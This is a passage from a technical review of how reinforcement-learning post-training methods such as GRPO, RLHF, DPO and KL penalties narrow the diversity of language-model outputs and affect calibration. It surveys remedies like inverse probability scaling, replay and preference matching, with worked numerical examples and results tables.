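### Sampling in proportion to reward

One group of remedies replaces the goal of maximum reward with a target distribution in which better responses are more likely and equally good ones can coexist. FlowRL, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a target proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(βr(y)), where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the reward. A policy π that matches this target satisfies

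log Z + log π(y) = βr(y) + log π_ref(y)

for every response y, where Z is the constant that makes the target probabilities sum to 1. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides and learns Z at the same time, which requires an additional network. With a 0/1 reward, the target keeps the reference model's proportions among correct responses.

Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, needs no extra network. It divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, estimated from its share p̂ of the sampled group:

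scaled reward = r / max(p̂, ε)

The floor ε prevents very large rewards for rare outcomes. With exact probabilities and no floor, the gradient for answer i becomes r_i − p_i R, where R is the sum of all possible answers' rewards. In the three-answer example, R is 2, so the logit changes are 0 for A, +0.6 for B and −0.6 for the wrong answer. One step gives probabilities of 0.486, 0.354 and 0.160, and the ratio of A to B falls from 2.5 to 1.37. The updates stop when each answer's probability equals its share of the total reward, here 50% each for A and B.

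Sinha and colleagues tested the method, combined with GRPO, on HypoSpace, a benchmark of small problems with many valid solutions. The model, Gemma-3 4B Instruct, had to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, block structures that fit a view from above, or logical expressions that fit a partial truth table. The results table shows the percentage of all valid solutions that the samples recovered, averaged over five seeds.

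| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are large gains in coverage, but the recovery rate does not measure how many of the samples were invalid. The result for causal graphs is also the best of the 15 combinations of group size and floor that Sinha and colleagues tried on that task. With the same floor of 0.2, recovery was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32, and 42.2% for groups of 64. They describe a trade-off between accurate frequency estimates and stable updates, and based on these results, the best setting seems hard to predict for a new task.

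The comparison is weaker evidence about FlowRL. On a grid with several equally good regions, FlowRL and GRPO both ended up in one region and were equally far from the target distribution (0.028, compared with 0.003 for inverse scaling). A policy that satisfied FlowRL's equation would have covered all the regions equally unless the reference model preferred one. FlowRL's training must have failed to reach the target, and tests by the developers of a competing method cannot establish whether it would fail elsewhere.

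Inverse scaling also helped a small chemical language model find candidate drug molecules. With 10,000 reward evaluations, the model found 7,371 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. It found 1,580 scoring above 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT. Sinha and colleagues replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with GRPO plus inverse scaling and did not report results for GRPO alone, so some of the gain may come from GRPO.

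Reward-proportional sampling lowers the average reward whenever rewards are graded. If one answer gets a reward of 1 and another gets 0.5, the model should give the worse answer a third of the time, for an average reward of 0.83 instead of 1. The method also depends on a definition of "the same outcome". If every response in a group counts as a different outcome, all the shares are equal, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the scaling. Diversity within an outcome can still disappear. In the grid with 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other, the model trained with inverse scaling still reached both goals but used only a few of the paths to each.

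### Treating correct and wrong responses differently

An entropy bonus rewards unlikely responses whether they are right or wrong. Gai and colleagues found that it helped on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but hurt on mathematics problems. An entropy penalty had the opposite effects. They relate these results to the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on a logic puzzle with 1.5 solutions and by 6.0% on mathematics with 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1.0% on an easier version of Countdown with 6.5 solutions and by 3.4% on the full version with 15.7. The effect rose with the number of solutions, as one would expect if diversity helps only when there are many to find, but four tasks are too few to establish a rule.

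Their method, differential smoothing, changes the GRPO advantage A_i of response y_i according to whether it is correct:

- correct: A_i − γ_p × log π(y_i)
- wrong: A_i + γ_n × log π(y_i)

Here π is the policy that produced the samples. Because log probabilities are negative, correct responses get a bonus and wrong ones get a penalty, both larger for less likely responses. With γ_p = 0.03, the value used for Countdown, a correct response with log probability −20 gains 0.6 and one with −60 gains 1.8. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, so the bonus as written also favours longer responses.

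The theoretical version computes these terms from the base model's probabilities and adds a KL penalty of strength β. At its optimum, the probability of a correct response is proportional to its base probability raised to the power 1 − γ_p/β. If γ_p is half of β, two correct responses whose probabilities have a ratio of 2.5 in the base model end up with a ratio of 1.58. The optimum is therefore flatter than the base model among correct responses and sharper among wrong ones. Gai and colleagues claim to prove that their approach can match or beat an entropy bonus on both correctness and diversity, but the proof assumes that the reward of every possible response is known. This assumption removes the sampling problem that they identified as a cause of collapse.

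The experiments don't depend on that assumption. On Countdown, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, differential smoothing raised pass@k by about 4% over GRPO at all values of k. Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by between 0.2% and 2.9% and pass@64 by between 0.5% and 6.7%. It needed only 16 samples to match GRPO's pass@64.

Differential smoothing's advantage over GRPO varied with the number of samples. At one sample, GRPO was 9.5 points better than the base model and differential smoothing was 12.7 points better. Between 16 and 128 samples, GRPO was slightly ahead of differential smoothing. At 8,192 samples, GRPO was 3.8 points worse than the base model, while differential smoothing was still 1.6 points better. Differential smoothing did not lower pass@1 in these tests, but it adds two coefficients to tune.

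### Keeping the base model's correct solutions

Changing the rewards of sampled responses can't reinforce a solution that no longer appears among the samples. Li and colleagues therefore store correct solutions before reinforcement learning begins. For each training problem, they sample 128 responses from the base model, discard the wrong ones, and keep up to three that differ most in meaning according to an embedding model.

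During training, their adaptive replay compares the current policy with the base model on each stored solution. Let d_t be the fall in the log probability of token t, and b the average of d_t over the solution. The solution gets the weight

max(1 − exp(−b), 0)

and each token gets a weight by the same formula, with d_t in place of b. If the tokens are on average half as likely as in the base model, the solution's weight is 0.5. If they are as likely as before, or more likely, it is 0. The total objective is the GRPO objective minus λ times a supervised loss with these weights, where λ sets the strength of replay.

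Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. Equation diversity in the table is the share of distinct equations among all equations in eight responses.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Equation diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Base | 20.9 | 44.2 | 0.513 |
| 0.5B | GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 | 0.442 |
| 0.5B | GRPO with replay | 24.9 | 46.9 | 0.484 |
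| 1.5B | Base | 36.7 | 59.9 | 0.482 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 37.9 | 60.2 | 0.401 |
| 1.5B | GRPO with replay | 41.2 | 61.1 | 0.435 |

Replay recovered about 60% of the lost equation diversity in the smaller model and about 40% in the larger one. The accuracy gains are less certain because one benchmark, AMC23, has only 40 problems but counts for a sixth of each average. Replay raised the smaller model's average pass@8 by 1.5 points, and 1.25 of those points came from solving three more AMC23 problems.

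Stronger replay would preserve more diversity but reduce learning. When Li and colleagues gave every stored solution full weight, the larger model's equation diversity rose to 0.476, close to the base model's, but its pass@1 fell to 38.5%. Diversity scores can also be misleading on their own. One competing method brought the smaller model's equation diversity to 0.987, but its pass@1 dropped to 5.3%. Replay also requires 960,000 responses from the base model before training starts, and it can't restore solutions that the base model never produced.

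Huang and colleagues have a similar aim but don't use stored solutions. Their conditional KL penalty applies only to changes in the proportions among correct responses, whereas an ordinary KL penalty discourages all departures from the reference model, including the shift from wrong to correct responses that training is meant to produce. For each correct response in a group, the method takes log(π/π_ref), subtracts the average over the group's correct responses, and lowers the reward in proportion to the result. Suppose a group has two correct responses, one now four times as likely as in the reference model and the other twice as likely. The first response's reward falls by 0.35 and the second's rises by 0.35, before multiplication by the penalty's strength. If both had become twice as likely, neither reward would change.

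In their tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this penalty preserved about as much entropy among correct responses as an ordinary KL penalty while allowing higher accuracy. It has no effect when a group contains fewer than two correct responses, so it does little on hard problems.

### Matching a distribution chosen in advance

Developers may want a particular mixture of outputs, such as solutions written in several languages. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, sort the responses in a group into categories and reward those in categories that are rarer than the developer requested. The exact reward depends on how they measure the distance between the requested share P* and the observed share P:

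| Distance | Reward for a response | P* = 0.2, P = 0.5 | P* = 0.2, P = 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | P* − P | −0.30 | +0.14 |
| Forward KL | P*/P − 1 | −0.60 | +2.20 |
| Reverse KL | log P* − log P | −0.92 | +1.16 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log((P* + P)/(2P)) | −0.18 | +0.37 |

The last column is for a category with one response in a group of 16. Forward KL gives that response by far the largest reward. The forward KL reward has the same form, up to a constant, as inverse probability scaling, with the requested share in place of the task reward.

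Kulkarni and colleagues add this reward to the correctness reward, which they weight between 0.55 and 0.90. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. One target distribution gave each language 20%, and another gave three languages a third each and the other two nothing. For non-uniform targets, the two KL rewards and the Jensen–Shannon reward came closer to the target shares than the squared-difference reward did.

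Training that rewarded only correct final answers moved the model from a nearly even mix of languages to Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and to Spanish on another, though nobody had asked for either language. The model concentrated on an arbitrary choice, much as the theories of drift and noise would predict, although it may also have been more accurate in some languages than in others.

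Like ordinary GRPO, the method can't reward a category that is missing from the group of sampled answers. The original model wrote nearly all its mathematics in English and nearly all its programs in Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues had to fine-tune it on examples from all five categories first. Matching the requested shares can also conflict with correctness when the model is better in some categories than in others. The weight on correctness determines how much each goal counts.

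### Reward shares and calibrated beliefs

A reward-proportional distribution can be far from calibrated. In the example of the doctor with two acceptable tests, inverse scaling pushes the model toward a 50/50 split between them. Confidence estimated from agreement among samples would then be only 0.5, even though either test is always a right choice.

The patient with one unknown illness is a different case, because each training example rewards only the diagnosis that turned out to be right. The ideal update for inverse scaling, averaged over patients with the same record, changes the logit of diagnosis i by P_i − q_i, where P_i is the share of patients with that illness and q_i is the model's probability. This is the update that reduces the log loss. It stops when the model's probabilities match the true shares of 60% appendicitis, 30% kidney stone and 10% bowel infection, so the model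 ends up calibrated.

The version combined with GRPO loses this property. When all the correct responses in a group give the same diagnosis, inverse scaling multiplies their rewards by the same number, and GRPO cancels that number when it divides by the standard deviation. For example, if two of eight responses are correct and agree, their rewards rise from 1 to 4, but every advantage in the group stays the same. On questions with a single right answer, this version therefore trains the model exactly as GRPO does, and still pushes it towards always answering "appendicitis".

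Differential smoothing and replay aim for variety among correct responses, and neither makes the probability of an answer match its chance of being right. Replay might still slow the growth of overconfidence on such patients, because the stored solutions for some of them would give kidney stone as the diagnosis. Li and colleagues tested replay only on mathematics problems, whose answers are fixed. In the subtitle of *MaD-RL*, "calibrating" language models means matching requested frequencies, so a developer would already have to know the odds to request 60/30/10 for this patient.

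## Preference training and the penalty for leaving the base model

RLHF and many RLVR recipes subtract from the reward a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, which is either the base model or, more often in RLHF, the model after supervised fine-tuning. Developers added the penalty mainly to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, but it also changes the optimal policy from one that uses only the highest-reward responses to a reweighted copy of the reference model. The strength of the penalty, β, and the gaps between rewards determine how much of the reference model's spread remains.

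### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training maximises the average of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

over responses y sampled from the policy π. Here r(y) is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

The optimum has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

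β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*.

When we compare two responses under the optimal policy, Z cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities equals their ratio under the reference model times exp(reward gap/β). With a 0/1 reward, two correct responses have the same reward, so they keep their relative probabilities from the reference model at every β. The odds of a correct response over a wrong one rise by a factor of exp(1/β). If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy is right 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1.

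### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence that a response is good, and π* is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the model can represent. On this interpretation, the penalty explains why RLHF can keep the original model's fluency and diversity, which reward maximisation alone destroys.

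The paper's simplest case is a strict rule, such as never using a curse word. Let b(y) be 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest (the paper swaps the two values by mistake). The target is π_ref(y) × b(y) / Z, which removes the unacceptable responses and rescales the others. With a 0/1 reward, the KL-penalised optimum approaches this filtered distribution as β approaches zero.

A posterior in this sense is not a calibrated belief about the world. Suppose the reference model already gives the true 60/30/10 split for the patient with abdominal pain. Each diagnosis's probability is also its average 0/1 reward, so the optimum is about 68/25/7 at β = 1 and 97.5/2.4/0.1 at β = 0.1. The penalty limits overconfidence here but doesn't remove it, because the probabilities are counted twice, in the reference model and in the reward.

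Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β. It also does not yet explain some regularities of RLHF, such as the finding that average reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during training.

### How a 70% preference becomes near-certainty

Reward models for RLHF usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

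exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the fitted reward gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability ratio of A to B by (7/3)^(1/β). The table shows A's share of the two responses' combined probability under this policy.

| β | Reference 50/50 | Reference 90/10 for A | Reference 90/10 for B |
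|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, β = 1 reproduces the annotators' 70/30 split, while β = 0.1 gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the majority response. A minority response can remain more likely at β = 1 if the reference model strongly favoured it, but at β = 0.1 the majority response is more likely in all three cases.

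Whether this amplification is harmful depends on the question. If A and B are a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, a restaurant choosing its menu would want to know about the 30% who prefer B. If A is the correct date of a battle and 30% of annotators got it wrong, a model that nearly always gives A is better than one that gives it 70% of the time. The share of annotators who prefer an answer is not the probability that it is correct, and some annotators may prefer an answer only because it sounds more confident.

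### Preference collapse and preference matching

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". They trace it to the reference model. If that model gives one of two responses almost no probability, the optimal policy does too, even when β = 1 and the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove this bias.

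Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt to check whether such lopsided cases occur. The reference model's relative probabilities for the two responses were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weak evidence that opinions disappear, because a longer string is usually far less likely than a shorter one that expresses the same opinion. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that differences in length are part of the cause.

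Their remedy, preference matching, drops the reference model and maximises the average of

r(y) − log π(y)

The second term, averaged over responses, is the entropy of the policy. The optimum is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all responses, so A and B get 70/30 whatever the reference model favoured. Xiao and colleagues arrive at this term by asking which functions R(π), added to the reward, have that optimum. The first-order conditions lead to the differential equation

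πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

whose solutions are R = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms contribute only constants to the average, so the entropy term is the only one that matters, and its weight must be exactly 1. An entropy bonus with weight 0.1 would again give 4,800 to 1.

The result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, that training finds the global optimum, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model extended to many responses. Xiao and colleagues intend it only for prompts without a single correct answer.

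Preference matching can fail badly when applied to all possible strings. A nonsense string whose reward is 5 points lower is only about 150 times less likely than a sensible one, and there are vastly more nonsense strings. With the small model OPT-1.3B, preference matching produced unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.) Xiao and colleagues therefore use −log π only where the reference probability is at least a threshold α, and keep the KL term elsewhere.

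The experiments used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Almost no response of 100 or more tokens has a total probability of even 0.1, so they presumably apply the threshold to each token. In that case, the matching guarantee covers only responses in which every token passes.

The experiments used a public dataset with 112,000 training examples of human preferences. Xiao and colleagues again used KL divergence, this time to measure the mismatch between the trained model's relative probabilities for two responses and those implied by the reward model. Their headline improvements of 29% and 41% come from these two comparisons.

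| Model | β | Method | Mismatch | Length (tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | Matching, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The mismatch fell in both models, but responses more than doubled in length, and entropy fell even though the method is meant to keep responses diverse. The 41% also depends on the unusual target used in these experiments, which is the fitted reward divided by β. At β = 0.1, a fitted preference of 70/30 becomes 4,800 to 1. Xiao and colleagues justify the division by suggesting that the rescaled reward may be closer to the annotators' true one. They measured agreement only with the reward model, so the results do not show whether the trained models reproduce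 the proportions of human opinion.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the KL-penalised optimum without fitting a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Only the difference between two rewards matters in the Bradley–Terry model, so the unknown Z cancels. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B becomes σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and

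m = log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))

Training minimises −log σ(βm) over the comparisons, with the preferred response in the place of A. If 70% of the labels for a pair favour A, the average loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.7. Then m is ln(7/3)/β, the same shift as in RLHF, so DPO also turns a 70/30 preference into 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1.

This equivalence needs labels in both directions. If a pair's only label favours A, the loss on that pair keeps falling as m grows, and no value of β stops B's probability from approaching zero. In RLHF, the penalty is a separate term, so any finite reward gap leaves B with some probability at the optimum. In DPO, early stopping and the influence of other comparisons on the same parameters may be all that limits the shift.

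The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. If A and B both start at 0.10 and fall to 0.05 and 0.005, m rises from 0 to 2.3 and the loss falls, even though the preferred response is now half as likely. The lost probability has moved to responses that no annotator compared. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so it includes no feedback on what the policy now produces instead. Xiao and colleagues mention this as a possible reason earlier studies found DPO weaker than reinforcement learning with a reward model.

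*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several responses succeed, comparing successes with failures does not determine how to divide probability among the successes. The paper studies agents that navigate grids or shop on a simulated website, where one task can have many solutions. Its method adds comparisons between two successful actions. The target ratio of their probabilities is the reference model's ratio raised to a power, usually 0.5, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. The ordinary DPO loss still handles failed actions.

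Ko and colleagues report that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way had the best combination of success and strategy coverage on three benchmarks. Improving the data alone helped less. Training ordinary DPO on comparisons between alternative actions from the same situation raised its success rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on two of the benchmarks, but had a mixed effect on the range of strategies in one of them. Collecting those comparisons also required a 122-billion-parameter expert model to try out the alternatives.

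### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states in a lemma that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, the KL-penalised optimum does too. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents the policy from collapsing.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They consider two responses with equal reference probabilities and rewards that differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the better response is exp(100), or roughly 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. The worse response has a non-zero probability, as the lemma requires, but nobody will ever sample it, so the lemma does not rule out collapse in practice.

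GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that, when rewards are equal, lowering the penalty never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, the strength of the penalty, β, determines which response is more likely. In one of their examples, one response has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13, and a weaker penalty favours the one with the higher reward.

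Their argument is convincing when rewards are unequal and the penalty is weak. When rewards are equal, "designed to mode collapse" is too strong. An optimum that keeps a 15-to-1 ratio between two correct answers is exactly as uneven as the reference model, so the objective has neither added nor removed diversity. Sinha and colleagues blame expected reward for collapse and think the penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning.

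GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with both answers correct. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, the more probable answer under the reference model. The objective cannot explain the few runs that gave only 2, so drift and sampling noise during reinforcement learning probably contributed.

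The proposed fix, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In each batch, it takes the response z that has the highest reference probability among those above a reward threshold. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

If z has a reference probability of 0.5 and another good response has 0.02, the other response gets a bonus of β × ln 25, which exactly offsets its lower reference probability. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs approached an even split without losing accuracy. Because MARA changes little besides the target, this supports the view that the target matters.

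The results on open-ended chat are less clear. With Qwen3-1.7B, the average number of functionally distinct responses was 3.96 after GRPO and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the type of KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Scores from a separate reward model rose from 1.32 with GRPO to 1.45 and 1.60 with MARA. On a measure of diversity in meaning, MARA did no better than GRPO and stayed below the original model. MARA also would not restore the 60/30/10 split for the patient, because each training record rewards only one diagnosis, leaving no others to equalise.

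### Is the direction of the divergence to blame?

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse form, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the forward form. Textbooks call the reverse form mode-seeking because a model that minimises it may fit one peak of a distribution and ignore the others. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) treats the standard use of reverse KL as a neglected reason why pass@k falls in RLVR, and proposes other divergences. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a reverse KL divergence to its target, so the model covers some likely regions of the target and neglects others.

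GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook behaviour appears when a model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks by minimising either form. But this reply is about the global optimum, and training may stop well short of it. Both explanations could be right, since Kruszewski and colleagues address how well the policy approximates its target, and GX-Chen and colleagues address the target itself.

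Switching the penalty to forward KL also changes the target, to

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the reference ratio. For unequal rewards the difference is large. With equal reference probabilities, rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.001, forward KL gives about 200 to 1 where reverse KL gives 10⁴³ to 1. The direction of the penalty therefore matters for graded rewards, but even the milder version leaves the second response with only half a percent of the probability.

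### How weak the penalty is in RLVR

Recent RLVR work uses values of β far too small for the penalty to preserve much uncertainty. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used 0.005 in its asynchronous experiments, where responses come from slightly outdated copies of the policy. At β = 0.005, a 0/1 reward multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷, so the optimum is practically the reference model with all wrong responses removed. For the patient, whose two likeliest diagnoses differ by 0.3 in average reward, the optimum favours appendicitis by about 10²⁶ to 1, which in practice is the same as having no penalty.

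Developers who select for accuracy have a reason to keep β low. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with values of β from 0.05 to 1, the weaker penalties gave higher accuracy.

The code may also apply a different penalty from the one in the formula. Computing the exact KL divergence would require a sum over all possible responses, so training software estimates it from sampled tokens. GRPO usually adds this estimate directly to the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the resulting gradient corresponds to a forward KL penalty on each token, instead of the intended reverse KL penalty. π* is therefore the optimum of the intended objective, but ordinary GRPO code trains on a somewhat different one.

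Another variant adds the log ratio, log(π/π_ref), to the loss. Its expected gradient is zero, so at any β it only adds noise and does not hold the policy near the reference model. Several runs with this variant became unstable. Subtracting the same log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient when the responses come from the current policy. At β = 0.05, this version outperformed the usual GRPO form for Qwen2.5-7B, with average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%.

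Even a weak penalty can stabilize training. In asynchronous training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the Countdown number puzzle, runs without a penalty were unstable, while the usual GRPO form and the log ratio in the reward both kept training stable at β = 0.005. Shah and colleagues compared accuracy and stability but did not test whether the corrected gradient also preserves more of the reference model's diversity.

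## What measurements of answer probabilities show

Researchers have used token probabilities and repeated samples to measure how post-training changes calibration. Some compare a base model with its post-trained version, so their results reflect everything developers do after pre-training. Others train an already post-trained model further and measure only the effect of the extra training. Papers often call the starting model "base" in both cases. The evidence that post-training damages calibration is much stronger in the comparisons with a true base model.

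### Early results on multiple-choice questions

Early measurements used multiple-choice questions and treated the probability a model assigned to an answer's letter as its confidence in that answer. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large base models were well calibrated on such questions. A version trained with RLHF was not, although adjusting its temperature removed most of the error.

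The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes a similar comparison, with two calibration plots for part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

An ECE of 0.074 looks small partly because the plots pool the probabilities of all four options. Suppose a model always gives 100% to one option and is wrong on 15% of the questions. It overestimates the probability of its chosen option by 0.15 on average and underestimates each of the other three by 0.05, so the pooled ECE is 0.075. On the chosen answers alone, the ECE would be 0.15. OpenAI compared the model only before and after post-training, so the plots don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

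*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025), a later study of open models, found that the models' miscalibrated probabilities still tend to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

Part of the miscalibration may come from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

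### Grouping free answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among free-text answers in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

The researchers asked for answers in a word or phrase, or in a full sentence. For mathematics only, they also asked for answers after step-by-step reasoning. Each prompt included five examples in the desired style. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1.

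For most of the mathematics problems, software extracted the final answer and standardised its notation. Full-sentence answers needed more judgement, so the language model Qwen3-14B reduced each one to a short answer. For factual questions, Qwen3-14B also grouped matching answers, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one. Nakkiran and colleagues took the largest group's share of the 50 samples as the tested model's confidence. They scored the results with a smoothed version of ECE that behaves roughly like ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

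Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, had found that calibration improved with model size.

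### Why theory predicts calibrated base models

Pre-training never rewards a model for predicting how often its answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that models become calibrated anyway because a miscalibrated model could lower its log loss with a simple adjustment.

Take all the questions on which the largest group of answers has 70% of the probability, and suppose the model is right on only 60% of them. Multiply the probability of every response in the largest group by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The average log loss changes by

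ln(0.3 + 0.7s) − 0.6 ln s

The loss is lowest at s ≈ 0.64, which reduces the confidence to exactly 0.60 and the loss by 0.023 per question. Whenever confidence and accuracy differ at any level of confidence, some factor lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds, so a model is calibrated in its top answer exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. Kalai and colleagues used a similar rescaling, but applied it to all responses above one probability threshold. The adjustment here applies to groups of responses with the same meaning, separately at each confidence level.

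Pre-training can find the improvement only if the model is able to carry it out, which is harder than it looks. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer it has to change the probabilities from the first word on. Let g be the probability that a response continuing with a given token ends up in the largest group. The adjusted probability of that token is proportional to

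old probability × (1 + (s − 1) × g)

With s = 0.64, a token that always leads to Paris gets a factor of 0.64, and a token that never leads there gets a factor of 1. A token such as "The", which might lead to Paris 70% of the time, gets 0.75. The model therefore has to estimate how likely its answer is to be Paris before writing that answer, but it doesn't have to estimate whether Paris is correct.

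The theory's testable prediction is that base models should be calibrated on questions where they can predict their likely answer in advance, but may not be calibrated where they reach the answer only through long reasoning. The prediction does not cover models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because their training does not minimise log loss.

Only the link between calibration and log loss has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pre-training finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and they can prove only weaker versions of this assumption. Their argument also requires the questions to resemble the pre-training data, so they would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

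Researchers tested whether models are better calibrated when their answers are easy to predict from the question. They added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to reproduce each model's own distribution of final answers to GSM8K problems, right or wrong, directly from the question. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. But the test has only 15 points, and nearly all the hard-to-predict cases involve step-by-step reasoning. The correlation may therefore add little to the observation that reasoning changes calibration.

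Both the theory and the measurements concern only the most likely answer. A model could give appendicitis a well-calibrated 60% and spread the other 40% over illnesses that such patients never have. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration of the whole answer distribution is too much to expect, because the model would have to learn far too many different adjustments. Good calibration in a base model therefore doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of its other answers are accurate.

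### The same families after post-training

Many of the post-trained models in the study were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.03 in the two styles without reasoning. The post-trained version had an error of 0.95 in one of these styles and 0.51 in the other.

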